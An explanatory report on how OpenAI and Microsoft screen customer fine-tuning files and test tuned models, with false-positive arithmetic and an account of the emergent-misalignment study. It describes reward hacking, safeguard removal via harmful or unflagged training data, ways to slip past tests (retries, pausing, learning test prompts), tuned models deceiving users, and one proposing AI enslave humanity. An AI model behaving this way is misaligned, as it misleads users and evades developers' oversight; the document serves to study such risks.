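# What AI Developers Can Still Control When Customers Fine-Tune Their Closed Models

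## How fine-tuning works when the model stays on the developer's servers

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights, billions of them in the bigger models. The weights determine how the model responds to text a user sends. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and it requires the weights and computers powerful enough to do the arithmetic. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and also change it.

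Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Others, including OpenAI for its most capable models, keep the weights on their own servers or a cloud partner's and sell access over the internet. The customer's software sends a question to those servers, which run the model and send back an answer without giving the customer the weights.

Customers can still adapt a closed model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The customer supplies the data and the developer does the training. According to OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), customers mostly want a model that does one task better or more cheaply. Not everyone needs fine-tuning, since well-written instructions in each request may be enough, according to OpenAI's *Model optimization*. But the savings can be large. The job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older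 OpenAI model, to explain to job seekers why a vacancy suited them. That let Indeed cut the text it sent with each request by 80% and increase the number of these messages from under a million a month to about 20 million.

The Indeed example comes from OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), which also reports that thousands of organisations trained hundreds of thousands of models in about seven months after the service opened in August 2023. Even if the total was only 200,000, that is almost 900 models a day. Staff could hardly read every training file at that rate, so most of the developer's checks have to run automatically.

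### Three methods of retraining

OpenAI, which under the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations* will take no new training jobs from January 6, 2027, has offered three main methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer writes example questions with the answers it wants. The training software calculates how probable the model's current weights make each answer, then adjusts the weights a little to make the answers more probable. It repeats this across the whole file, and one full pass is called an epoch. The tuned model learns to reproduce whatever features the answers share, including tone, length and layout, whether or not the customer meant to teach them. The method needs little data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* gives a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. It advises against using the method to add entirely new knowledge.

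Direct preference optimization works from pairs. Each example holds one question and two answers, one of them marked as preferred. In the sample pair in OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, the question is how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer gives the cloud and the day's high and low, while the rejected one offers only that it is not particularly cold. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, by reducing this quantity for each pair:

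$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_{\text{preferred}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Here Δ is how far the logarithm of an answer's probability has moved since training began, and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. Once the gap between the two answers' Δ values is wide enough, the quantity is close to zero and training nearly stops changing the model. The customer sets β between 0 and 2. With a high β, this happens at a smaller gap, so the tuned model stays closer to its old behaviour.

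Preference pairs suit matters of taste, such as politeness, that have no single correct answer. Microsoft, OpenAI's cloud partner, also offers this method and notes that many customers already have preference data in their user logs. A check that ignores which replies are marked as preferred cannot distinguish a training file that teaches politeness from one that teaches rudeness, because both can contain the same replies.

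Reinforcement fine-tuning uses scores instead of example answers. For each question in the file, the system samples several answers from the model, a grader defined by the customer scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In the example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half the score depends on an exact match with the right label ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and the other half is a second AI model's score for the explanation. The method fails if the model never gets the task right, because there is no success to reinforce, and it works badly if lucky guesses score well. If the grader rewards the wrong thing, the model can also learn to give wrong answers that score well, which researchers call reward hacking. Much of what the customer is teaching the model is in the grader, so a developer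 that reads only the data file will miss it.

### One job, from upload to use

Suppose a chain of clinics wants an assistant for its website that books and moves appointments, explains how to prepare for a blood test, and passes anything about symptoms to a nurse. The last rule is required because OpenAI does not intend its services for personalised diagnosis or treatment. Staff collect 1,200 past conversations, remove the patients' names, rewrite the poor replies, and set aside 200 of the conversations for their own testing.

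The clinics upload the remaining 1,000 conversations as a single file, one per line. The developer now has everything the clinics intend to teach the model, knows which account sent it, and can refuse the file. It may not check the file at upload, though. For reinforcement jobs, OpenAI starts its automated screening when the customer starts a training job, and a file that has passed can be used in further jobs without delay.

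Next the clinics create the job. They name the training file, the method and the base model, which is the model before their fine-tuning. The base may be a model that the customer tuned earlier. In that case the new file contains only the latest training data, and the developer needs its records of the earlier jobs, which it has. The entry for each job in OpenAI's *Jobs* includes the organisation, the base model, the file, the method and a status that runs from validating files through queued and running to succeeded, failed or cancelled. Both the customer and the developer can pause or cancel the job, the developer because the job runs on its own or its partner's computers.

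While a supervised job runs, OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a full working copy of the model, at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three. Customers use an earlier one when the final version has memorised the training examples and handles new questions badly. A safety check on only the final version would therefore miss other models that customers can use. When a customer pauses a reinforcement job, OpenAI runs its normal safety screening on the resulting snapshot before the customer can use it.

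When training ends, the developer can test the tuned model before giving the customer access. OpenAI runs a safety test across 13 categories of harmful output and blocks the model if too many examples in any one category fail. The clinics also run their own 200 conversations, because a test for hateful or violent text will not catch an assistant that gives the wrong opening hours.

The developer then gives the tuned model a private name, which is its address on the developer's servers. The clinics put this name into their website's software, which sends each patient's question to the developer and receives the answer. The clinics never receive the model itself, so they can't copy it or run it elsewhere.

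This last stage continues for as long as the clinics use the assistant, and the developer is involved throughout. It can refuse a single request, switch off the tuned model or close the account. How much it can monitor varies. OpenAI stores responses from one of its main interfaces for 30 days by default, but some organisations have logging switched off, which would make it much harder to find a problem that shows only over weeks of conversations. The developer also can't see what happens at the clinics, such as whether a receptionist corrects the assistant's mistakes or a patient acts on them.

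If the developer had instead published the weights, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models, the clinics could download them, train on the same 1,000 conversations using rented computers, and run the result on their own server, with or without testing it. This would appeal to the clinics because patients' messages would not need to reach the developer. But the developer could not read the training file, halt the training job, test the tuned model or refuse requests. If a newspaper reported a year later that the assistant had been telling diabetics to skip their insulin, the developer could ask the clinics to stop using it but could not shut it off.

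### Control actions and feedback

Safety engineers for aircraft and power plants have terms for this difference. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding how a complex system can cause harm even when none of its parts breaks. The method treats a system as a set of loops. In each loop, a controller takes control actions, which change or constrain what something else does, and receives feedback, which is information about what is happening and whether its actions had an effect. For example, air traffic control is a controller, its instructions to pilots are control actions, and the pilots' reports are feedback.

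For the clinics' job, the developer is the controller. Its control actions are rejecting the file, blocking the tuned model, and closing the account. It gets feedback from the file screening, the safety test, the record of requests, and outside complaints. None of this assumes that the customer cooperates. Leveson and Thomas state that drawing a control action on a diagram does not mean anyone will obey it, and some customers will lie about what their model is for.

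Poor feedback can spoil a control action that otherwise works. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the small dip of the nose that pilots feel as an aircraft stops, so they pressed longer and harder than necessary. False feedback is worse. On NASA's Mars Polar Lander spacecraft, the landing legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, and the software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

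Leveson and Thomas also describe two faults that can show up as soon as someone draws the loops. A controller may be able to act but lack the information to act well, or the information may reach someone who can't act on it. A closed service that keeps no logs risks the first fault. The developer with the newspaper report about insulin has the second, and better monitoring would not fix it.

An available control action is not necessarily safe to use. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a control action can lead to harm, and claim that the list is provably complete. Their running example is an aircraft's automatic brake, and the last column applies the list to the clinics.

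| How the control action goes wrong | Automatic brake | Fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken | The system does not brake after landing | The clinics' file contains old replies telling patients to double up on missed doses, and the developer accepts it |
| Taken when it does harm | The system brakes during a normal take-off | The developer rejects a harmless file because some patients mention self-harm |
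| Taken at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The system brakes too long after touchdown | The developer runs its safety test after the assistant is already answering patients |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The system releases the brake before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | The developer watches the tuned model's answers for a month, then stops, while the clinics go on using it |

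The rejected file is a false positive, a harmless file that a check wrongly flags. Whether it counts as a safety problem depends on which losses the analysis sets out to prevent. Leveson and Thomas begin by asking a system's stakeholders which losses they cannot accept, and these may include a failed mission or unhappy customers as well as injuries. A developer that lists only misuse will never record a false positive as a fault, even if it turns away many clinics.

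The fourth kind of error applies only to actions that last, such as monitoring and account suspensions, and not to instantaneous ones, such as rejecting a file. For example, a suspension has continued too long if it remains in place after a successful appeal. A control action can also be the right kind but too weak, such as a warning to a customer who is plainly running a fraud. Leveson and Thomas treat this as a variety of the second error.

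The analysis method does not let an analyst dismiss an error because a later safeguard ought to catch it, since it assumes the worst case, in which that safeguard also fails. So a developer cannot excuse careless file screening because it will test the model afterwards. This rule is demanding for a closed service, which has several chances to catch the same bad fine-tuning job. Once the weights are public, there are no later chances, and the developer's own control actions have to come before release. How much the developer loses in practice depends on how well the checks in a closed service perform, and on which control actions remain possible under each way of giving access to a model.

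## Screening the training data: OpenAI's and Microsoft's file checks

A developer's earliest chance to stop a harmful fine-tuning job is to check the customer's training file before training starts. OpenAI promised such checks when it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023. According to its *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, all training data goes through two automatic systems. One is the Moderation API, which scores text for categories of harm such as hate and violence and is also available to customers. The other runs on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. OpenAI did not explain how either system classifies text or how many bad lines a file may contain.

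A customer whose file fails gets a short message. One customer quoted it in full in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's public forum that was active in August 2025. OpenAI tells the customer that the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or that it tries to make the model produce output that violates them. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some. The second reason is vaguer and seems to let OpenAI refuse a file for its apparent purpose even if few of its examples are objectionable. The message doesn't identify the examples or the policy they violate.

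Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, has documented its check more fully. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check, run before training starts, for four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the check finds any above a severity level that Microsoft does not state, the job fails, the customer receives a message naming the categories, and Microsoft does not charge for the job.

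The waived charge is small. At OpenAI's 2023 price, training on a file of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) cost $2.40 for three passes. If the clinics' 1,000 conversations averaged 400 tokens each, training on them would have cost about $10. The main burden of a refusal is the time the clinics' staff spend working out what was wrong.

Microsoft's four categories also suit the clinics badly, because disturbing text is a poor guide to which files are dangerous. Old replies that tell patients to double up on missed doses contain no violence, sex or hate, and a check for self-harm would probably miss them too. But the self-harm check might well flag a conversation in which a patient mentions cutting himself and the assistant correctly refers him to a nurse.

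Microsoft runs these checks in a private workspace for each customer. It does not store the training data in connection with them, and keeps only the final verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. The clinics would want that promise, since their file comes from patients' conversations. But it leaves Microsoft little evidence to review if a customer disputes a refusal, or if Microsoft wants to know how often its check is wrong.

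Other providers describe less about how they check training files. Anthropic has let customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, one of its smaller models, through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) promises that training data stays within the customer's own Amazon environment and that the tuning technique preserves the model's low risk of harmful output, but it mentions no file check. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes automated tests of models' responses and warns customers that they may have to pay for tuning jobs that fail them. It describes no file check either, and AWS omits the warning about payment from a newer edition for its European cloud. Google's software reference for tuning, *Interface SupervisedTuningDataStats*, shows that Google can drop single examples from a customer's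 file and give a reason for each, but the listed reasons are technical, such as too much text or an invalid image.

### Files with questions but no answers

A file check works best when the file contains the answers the customer wants, as in supervised fine-tuning. A file for reinforcement fine-tuning may contain only questions and any values the grader needs for scoring. In the security-policy example, each line also includes the correct label and a sample explanation, which can be checked. But a grader that uses written instructions may not need such values, which leaves only the questions to check.

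Suppose the clinics use this method on 1,000 real patient questions, with a grader that takes points off any answer referring the patient to a nurse, because nurses' time is expensive. The tuned model would learn to keep worried patients away from the nurses, and nobody could tell that from the file, because every question in it is harmless.

OpenAI describes automated screening of the training file and the test file that measures progress, but doesn't mention the grader. The customer submits the grader with the job, so OpenAI could screen it too. The grader in the security example is mostly ordinary text, including the company's whole policy and a scoring scale with worked cases. Other graders are program code, and a tool that looks for hateful or violent language is little use for checking them.

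A developer could instead look at what the grader rewards. OpenAI already records questions, answers and scores at intervals during a reinforcement job so that customers can follow progress. If OpenAI checked the highest-scoring answers in those records while the job was running, it could catch the clinics' assistant learning to avoid the nurses.

### What a small error rate does to 1,000 lines

For an ordinary supervised file, much depends on how many flagged lines the developer tolerates. Suppose that all of the clinics' 1,000 conversations are harmless, and that the check wrongly flags one harmless line in a thousand. The chance that it flags none of them is

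$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

A clean file of this size collects one flag on average. If the developer refuses any file with a flag, the clinics' file fails about 63% of the time even with nothing wrong in it, but if the developer refuses only at the sixth flag, it fails only about 0.06% of the time.

But tolerating a few flagged lines lets some harmful ones through. If the check catches nine harmful lines out of ten, a 1,000-line file with five harmful lines would pass slightly more than half the time, and all five would go into training. A fixed limit also blocks most large files, because a clean file of 10,000 lines would collect about ten false flags, and the developer would refuse it 93% of the time. Setting the limit as a share of the file would fix this, but a limit of 0.5% would allow 50 flagged lines in a 10,000-line file, which could be a lot of harmful data.

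Another possibility is to drop the flagged lines and train on the rest, as Google does with examples that have technical faults.

| Rule | Clean file of 1,000 lines | Clean file of 10,000 lines | 1,000 lines, five of them harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at the first flag | Fails 63% of the time | Almost always fails | Almost always fails |
| Refuse at the sixth flag | Fails 0.06% of the time | Fails 93% of the time | Passes 54% of the time, with all five harmful lines |
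| Drop flagged lines, train on the rest | Loses about 1 line | Loses about 10 lines | Trains, usually with one harmful line left or none |

Dropping the flagged lines looks best on these numbers, and it probably is best for the clinics. It would not suit a customer who needs those lines, such as a company training a model to recognise threats. It also lets a customer with a plainly malicious file train on whatever lines remain, whereas refusing the file would at least stop that job.

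These calculations assume that false flags occur independently, but real errors cluster. If the clinics treat many people with depression, 40 of their conversations may contain the same words that trigger the check. Their file would then fail under the five-flag rule, no matter how low the error rate was across all customers.

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft publishes its error rates or its limits, so outsiders can't tell how closely either company's check matches any row of the table. The choice of limit matters a lot at the scale OpenAI reported for the service's first seven months. If customers had sent 200,000 clean files like the clinics', refusing at the sixth flag would have turned away about 120, and refusing at the first flag about 126,000.

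### The ten examples of 2023

The case for strict screening rests partly on a 2023 study by researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM. They reported that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with a wide range of harmful requests. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a summary for policymakers, adds that the researchers used the publicly available fine-tuning service. OpenAI had announced its two file checks when it opened that service, so the checks evidently let the examples through.

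The August 2023 announcement mentions only checks on training data, but OpenAI and Microsoft now also test the finished model before the customer can use it. The file check also seems to have become stricter for newer models. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a forum thread last active in October 2025, a customer reports that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but refused it for every GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model the customer tried. An academic in another thread reports the same experience after moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o mini.

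A file of ten openly harmful examples would probably fail today. If a check catches 90% of harmful lines, it would flag about nine of the ten, and the file would be rejected under any sensible limit. Even if the ten were mixed with 990 clean lines, the file would exceed a limit of five flags about 99.9% of the time.

But the researchers also removed safeguards with examples that moderation tools did not flag, and Stanford HAI concludes that detecting harmful training data is not enough to stop a determined customer. Changing the limit would not stop harmful lines that the check can't recognise, because it doesn't count them, or a set of examples that is harmful only as a whole. A lower limit would mostly turn away more honest customers.

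### Refused files and the missing appeal

Some of those customers have complained on the company's forum, the OpenAI Developer Community, where refused files were still under discussion in October 2025. In one of the longer threads, *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic was training GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse. OpenAI refused the training file, which included crude language and political argument. OpenAI's support service suggested removing the offending examples, but the academic replied that this would make the results impossible to compare with earlier ones. OpenAI also refused a second file, which used a public benchmark of political opinions from Twitter.

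The most common complaint is that the public Moderation API doesn't predict whether OpenAI will accept a training file. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, one customer removed the 17 of 900 lines that the API had flagged, and OpenAI still refused the file. Another removed every example flagged in any category, leaving 6% of the original file, and OpenAI refused that too.

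OpenAI's announcement offers a likely explanation. It described two checks, the Moderation API and a GPT-4 system, so a file can pass the first and still fail the second. Customers cannot run the GPT-4 system on their own data. When OpenAI's support service advised the academic to check the file with the Moderation API first, that advice covered only one of the two checks.

Cohen (2024) describes a similar problem for Microsoft's customers in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*. Cohen cleaned a file with OpenAI's tool, but it then failed Microsoft's check for violence. Some of the data came from films and television shows. Cohen asked whether Microsoft knew that the two checks gave different results.

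An error rate can't be estimated from these reports, because customers whose files pass have no reason to post and forum readers can't inspect the data. Customers may also be wrong about how well they have cleaned their data. Cohen's published cleaning script, for example, sets a very strict limit but never applies it, so it removed only the lines that OpenAI's tool flagged outright. Still, the customers who complained agree that OpenAI's message doesn't identify any specific line, and the text of the message confirms this.

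A harmless file could fail because some good uses need offensive text. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku to moderate comments on internet forums, including insults, threats and explicit content, and accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6%. Any check that ignores the purpose of such training data is likely to flag it. One poster in the academic's thread wrote that OpenAI's check made fine-tuning with moderation examples effectively impossible, though it had worked without trouble on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

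A customer whose unusual but legitimate file is refused needs a way to appeal. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, a customer whose therapy assistant was refused reports finding no appeal process, and says ChatGPT had responded well to the same material one item at a time. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a customer emailed OpenAI for an exemption, as its support service had advised, and had no reply after almost three weeks. OpenAI does sometimes correct its checks. When a customer reported in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a dataset that had once produced an acceptable model no longer did, a reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. That update fixed a fault in the system, but a customer with an unusual file needs a decision about that file.

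### How much a provider should explain

Neither company seems to have explained why it keeps its limits private, but the likely reason is that publishing them would help people get harmful data past the check. If OpenAI announced that it tolerated five flagged lines in a thousand, a malicious customer could include exactly five. Telling customers which lines were flagged is also risky, because a malicious customer could reword them and try again.

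That is a good reason to hide the limit but a weaker reason to hide the flagged lines, because a malicious customer can already test single lines on the Moderation API. The most capable attackers may never see a refusal, since the 2023 researchers succeeded with data that moderation tools didn't flag.

OpenAI doesn't explain why it rejects a file, so honest customers have to guess. In *Fine tuning is almost impossible*, a customer describes uploading entries one at a time to find out which ones OpenAI would accept. A poster in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* cut a file from 120 lines to 15 before it passed. A customer who sends one small file after another to see what gets through must look much like an attacker to OpenAI. Withholding the reasons makes this behaviour common among harmless customers, and so less useful as a warning sign.

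Microsoft has shown that a provider can identify flagged lines in a training file without disclosing the limit it applies. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, quotes a failure message with a count of 70 for violence and a field for sample line numbers. This didn't help Ayala, whose organisation needed those lines to train a classifier. Microsoft had already allowed the organisation to change the content filters on its deployed models, and Ayala asked whether the training check could be changed too. The answer was probably no, because Microsoft describes its evaluation thresholds as fixed and separate from customers' filter settings.

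Ayala needed someone with the authority to approve her file. Whether a provider can afford to employ such people depends mainly on how accurate its check is. Based on the figures for 200,000 clean files, refusing at the sixth flag would wrongly turn away about four customers a week, which one employee could handle. Refusing at the first flag would wrongly turn away about 600 a day. A provider that offered appeals and couldn't keep up with them would at least learn that its check was refusing too many harmless files.

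## Testing the tuned model before use: OpenAI's thirteen categories

After training, OpenAI and Microsoft also test the finished model. When Microsoft introduced its test for GPT-4 fine-tuning, it gave deliberate misuse as a reason. But fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer doesn't intend it, as Stanford HAI points out. The clinics could send a file with no harmful content and get back an assistant that answers requests it should refuse.

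### What OpenAI tests and what the customer sees

A customer posted a timestamped job log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a forum thread from February 2026. The job trained for 47 minutes. OpenAI's system then saved two checkpoints, created the tuned model and started the safety test, all in the same second. The test's name, "refusals_v3", suggests that OpenAI sends the model requests it ought to refuse and counts how often it complies. OpenAI doesn't publish the requests or explain how it judges the answers.

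OpenAI sorts the results into 13 categories. Three cover hate and threats: hateful content about groups such as a religion or nationality, hateful content that also threatens violence, and threatening harassment of anyone. Two cover self-harm, and two cover sexual content, one of which is limited to content involving minors. One covers violence, and one, called "illicit", covers instructions for illegal acts such as shoplifting. OpenAI defines the other four (advice, propaganda, sensitive data and highly sensitive data) mostly by reference to its own policies. It defines "advice" only as advice or guidance that violates those policies. This leaves unclear whether the category includes telling a patient to double up on missed doses, which the clinics might want to know.

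The category for self-harm intent is also odd, because it covers text in which the speaker is harming themselves or plans to. A patient might write this, but an assistant hardly ever would. OpenAI probably took the category from a tool that classifies text written by anyone, including users.

Each category has its own pass threshold, so OpenAI can be much stricter about sexual content involving minors than about violence, which it defines to include any depiction of death or injury. OpenAI blocks any model that fails even one category.

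The customer then gets a message naming the failed categories. The results also appear on the job's page, and customers can find details of each category's result by searching the job's event record for entries of the type "moderation_checks". OpenAI's *List fine-tuning events*, the technical reference for that record, lists only the types "message" and "metrics", so a customer who wrote software from the reference alone would not know to look for "moderation_checks".

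OpenAI doesn't offer to show customers the prompts that the model failed on. This secrecy is easier to defend than secrecy about training files, which are the customer's own, because a customer who had the test prompts could train the model to refuse only those.

OpenAI suggests that customers fix a blocked model by adding training data, and it points them to its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. A poster in the February thread warns that this can backfire. If the clinics add examples in which the assistant declines dangerous requests, the file check may refuse the file because it contains those requests. OpenAI could avoid this by judging the request and the reply together.

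### Microsoft's simulated conversations

On Azure, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model, as it does with the base models, and looks for the four kinds of harm its file check covers. A conversation can show that a model refuses a request at first but gives in when the user persists, which single questions would miss. But the four categories don't cover crime in general, so a model that explained how to launder money could pass on Azure and fail under OpenAI's "illicit" category.

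Microsoft doesn't explain who or what plays the user in its fine-tuning test. The *Transparency Note for Azure AI Studio safety evaluations* describes a more general tool, in which one GPT-4 model writes hostile prompts and a second rates the risk of each answer, from very low to high, and gives its reasoning. The fine-tuning test uses Microsoft's built-in risk metrics, so it probably works in a similar way. If so, the second model will sometimes rate answers wrongly, and Microsoft may block a customer whose model is safe.

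Because Microsoft's thresholds are fixed, a publisher of crime novels has to meet the same limit for violence as a bank. When a model fails, Microsoft names the categories it failed, asks the customer to review the training data and resubmit the job, and doesn't charge for the training. Microsoft keeps only the pass-or-fail result, so its engineers can't look up how close a blocked model came to passing.

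Like OpenAI, Microsoft tests a model when the customer pauses its training. *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning* (Muralidharan, 2025) announced that Azure customers could pause more kinds of job, and that pausing produces a usable checkpoint after a safety evaluation. Without that evaluation, a customer could pause a job one step before the end and keep an untested model almost identical to the finished one.

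OpenAI's handling of ordinary checkpoints is less clear. It tells customers to wait until a job succeeds before they use its checkpoints, so a failed test should block those too. But OpenAI describes testing only "the resulting model" and doesn't mention a separate test for each checkpoint. This matters most in reinforcement fine-tuning, where OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints that scored highest with the customer's grader. If the grader rewards harmful behaviour, those three are likely to be the most harmful.

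Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* also describes an option to deploy a model automatically once training succeeds. If the clinics chose it, Microsoft's test would be the last check before patients could use the assistant, and nobody at the clinics would have tried it. The guide lists eleven models that customers can tune, four of them open-source, but Microsoft's page on safety evaluation names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. A customer can't tell from these two documents whether the test applies to the other models.

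### What the threshold and the number of prompts do

OpenAI publishes neither its thresholds nor the number of prompts in each category, so the effect of either has to be worked out on invented numbers. Suppose that a category has 100 prompts and a model passes with five or fewer failures. Let p be the model's true failure rate, meaning the share of all such requests that it would answer harmfully. The chance that it passes is

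$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{100}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{100-k}$$

A model with a true failure rate of 2% has about a 98% chance of passing the test. That chance falls to 62% at a true rate of 5%, 6% at 10%, and 0.2% at 15%. The test is therefore good at distinguishing a 2% model from a 15% model but poor at judging models near the limit.

The model has to pass thirteen of these tests, however. If its true rate is 2% in every category, and the categories are independent, its chance of passing them all is

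$$0.985^{13} \approx 0.82$$

OpenAI would then block the model 18% of the time, even though it would almost certainly pass any one category. OpenAI's early figures imply 900 models a day, so if all of them were this good, it would block about 160 a day. The real number would be lower because the categories overlap. A model that writes hateful threats, for example, will tend to fail both "hate" and "hate/threatening". If failures coincided completely, OpenAI would block only about 1.5% of these models, the rate for a single category.

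A developer can change the threshold or the number of prompts, and the two changes do different things.

| True failure rate | Passes with 100 prompts, 5 failures allowed | Passes with 100 prompts, 2 failures allowed | Passes with 400 prompts, 20 failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 68% | 99.99% |
| 5% | 62% | 12% | 56% |
| 10% | 6% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 15% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
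| 2% in all thirteen categories | 82% | 0.6% | 99.9% |

A stricter threshold blocks more bad models, but also more good ones. With only two failures allowed, the 10% model almost never passes, but a model that fails 2% of the time in every category is blocked more than 99% of the time. Few customers would keep using a service that rejected so many good models.

Using more prompts makes the test better at separating models above the limit from models below it. With 400 prompts and the same 5% limit, the 10% model passes once in about 5,000 attempts, and the 2% model almost always passes all thirteen categories. The 5% model still has roughly an even chance, however many prompts are used, because its rate is exactly at the limit.

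The more accurate test takes more computing. It needs 5,200 answers for each model instead of 1,300, or about 4.7 million a day for 900 models. At an average of 300 tokens per answer and a cost to OpenAI of one dollar per million tokens, the answers would cost about $1,400 a day, plus the cost of judging them. This is a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size, although OpenAI doesn't bill reinforcement customers for the time its safety tests take. Writing 5,200 meaningfully different prompts is probably harder than paying for the answers.

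Even the larger test provides little information about rare failures. A model that fails 3% of the time would still get a perfect score on 100 prompts about once in 20 attempts. A model that answers one harmful request in a thousand would pass either version almost every time.

Retries also weaken the test. If every new job gets a fresh test, a customer whose model gives failing answers 10% of the time in one category has about an even chance of passing at least once in twelve attempts. The developer of a closed service can deal with this by counting each account's attempts, since it knows which account submitted each job.

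### Faults in running the test

Some customers have had trouble with the test itself. In the October 2025 thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer's dataset stopped producing an acceptable model, even though the customer had kept the same data, settings and random seed. The dataset contained questions about analysing data, answered with lists of steps, which is far from all thirteen categories.

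Chance could explain the change. In the invented test, a model with a 5% failure rate in one category would pass once and then fail the next time about 24% of the time. But the forum reply about an update points to a fault in the system. The customer could not tell which it was. OpenAI could find out by running the test daily on an untuned base model, since a sudden change in that model's score would mean the test had changed.

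In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, customers received an error instead of a verdict. The message named the category in which the test had broken down, such as hate, illicit or sexual content. One customer's data was unrelated to any of these. The thread has the same reply about an update. When someone asked for a written account of the fault and the fix, the person who had replied had nothing further to share. Another customer later reported that the errors continued.

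In the February 2026 log, the test never finished. It started at 16:18 and restarted at 16:29 and 16:59 because of an internal error. After the third attempt, OpenAI's system marked the job as failed. Other customers reported the same problem that week with unrelated data. *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* describes its return in May. The user who posted it had seen three jobs fail on two models, and asked whether a model is usable when the test breaks for reasons unrelated to its content. Two months later, OpenAI's forum index showed no replies.

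Marking those jobs as failed is the safer choice. If OpenAI released models whenever its test was down, a malicious customer could avoid the test by waiting for an outage. But customers would also expect to see "failed" after a model had given harmful answers, and two customers in the February thread had already tried several different datasets, looking for a fault that was not in their data. Leveson and Thomas would call this false feedback. A separate "not tested" status would fix it. OpenAI could also keep the trained model and repeat only the test, which would save customers the training time. The advice in the earlier threads was to wait a day or two and retry the whole job.

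### What the thirteen categories leave out

The thirteen categories would miss an assistant that cancelled the wrong patient's scan, just as they would miss wrong opening hours. The version that learned from a badly designed grader to keep worried patients away from nurses would probably pass too.

OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests, and the same arithmetic applies. Suppose that 30 of the clinics' 200 test conversations mention symptoms, and the assistant correctly passes all 30 to a nurse. A model that failed in one in ten such conversations would still pass on all 30 about 4% of the time. The clinics can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 10%, but a rate just under that could still be dangerous, since a missed symptom could be a heart attack. They would need 300 such conversations without an error to be equally confident of a rate below 1%.

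The categories also don't measure skill. The illicit category can catch a model that gives criminal instructions, but passing it doesn't show how much the model has learned. A model trained on years of specialist work in chemistry or computer security might refuse every test request and still be far more useful than the base model to someone whose requests sound innocent. To detect this, a developer would have to give both models the same hard technical problems and compare their scores. That comparison is expensive, and for most customers, including the clinics, it would find nothing. It would make sense for large technical datasets, but neither OpenAI's guide nor Microsoft's mentions it.

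Microsoft warns that a tuned chat model may not perform as expected unless the customer gives it the same standing instructions it was trained with. A test without the clinics' instructions would therefore examine a somewhat different assistant from the one patients talk to, and neither company explains whether its test includes them. Researchers have also produced tuned models that pass sampled tests but behave differently elsewhere.

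None of the thirteen categories specifically covers a general change in a model's disposition, such as a new tendency to deceive or manipulate users. Such a change might cause some failures under "hate" or "self-harm/instructions". The developer would then tell the customer to add better examples on those subjects, and the model might pass the next test with the underlying change still there. Fine-tuning on just one narrow task can cause a change this broad, as an experiment with insecure code showed.

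## A narrow training set that changed the whole model: the insecure-code experiment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported on fine-tuning GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, only on insecure computer code. The tuned model wrote insecure code, as intended, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving users. Betley and colleagues named the spread of misalignment from one narrow subject to unrelated ones "emergent misalignment". *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

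The training file paired 6,000 requests for Python coding help with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the assistant didn't mention them. After training, Betley and colleagues asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck and what it would ask for if it had one wish. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), about 20% of the tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. One answer proposed that AI should enslave humanity.

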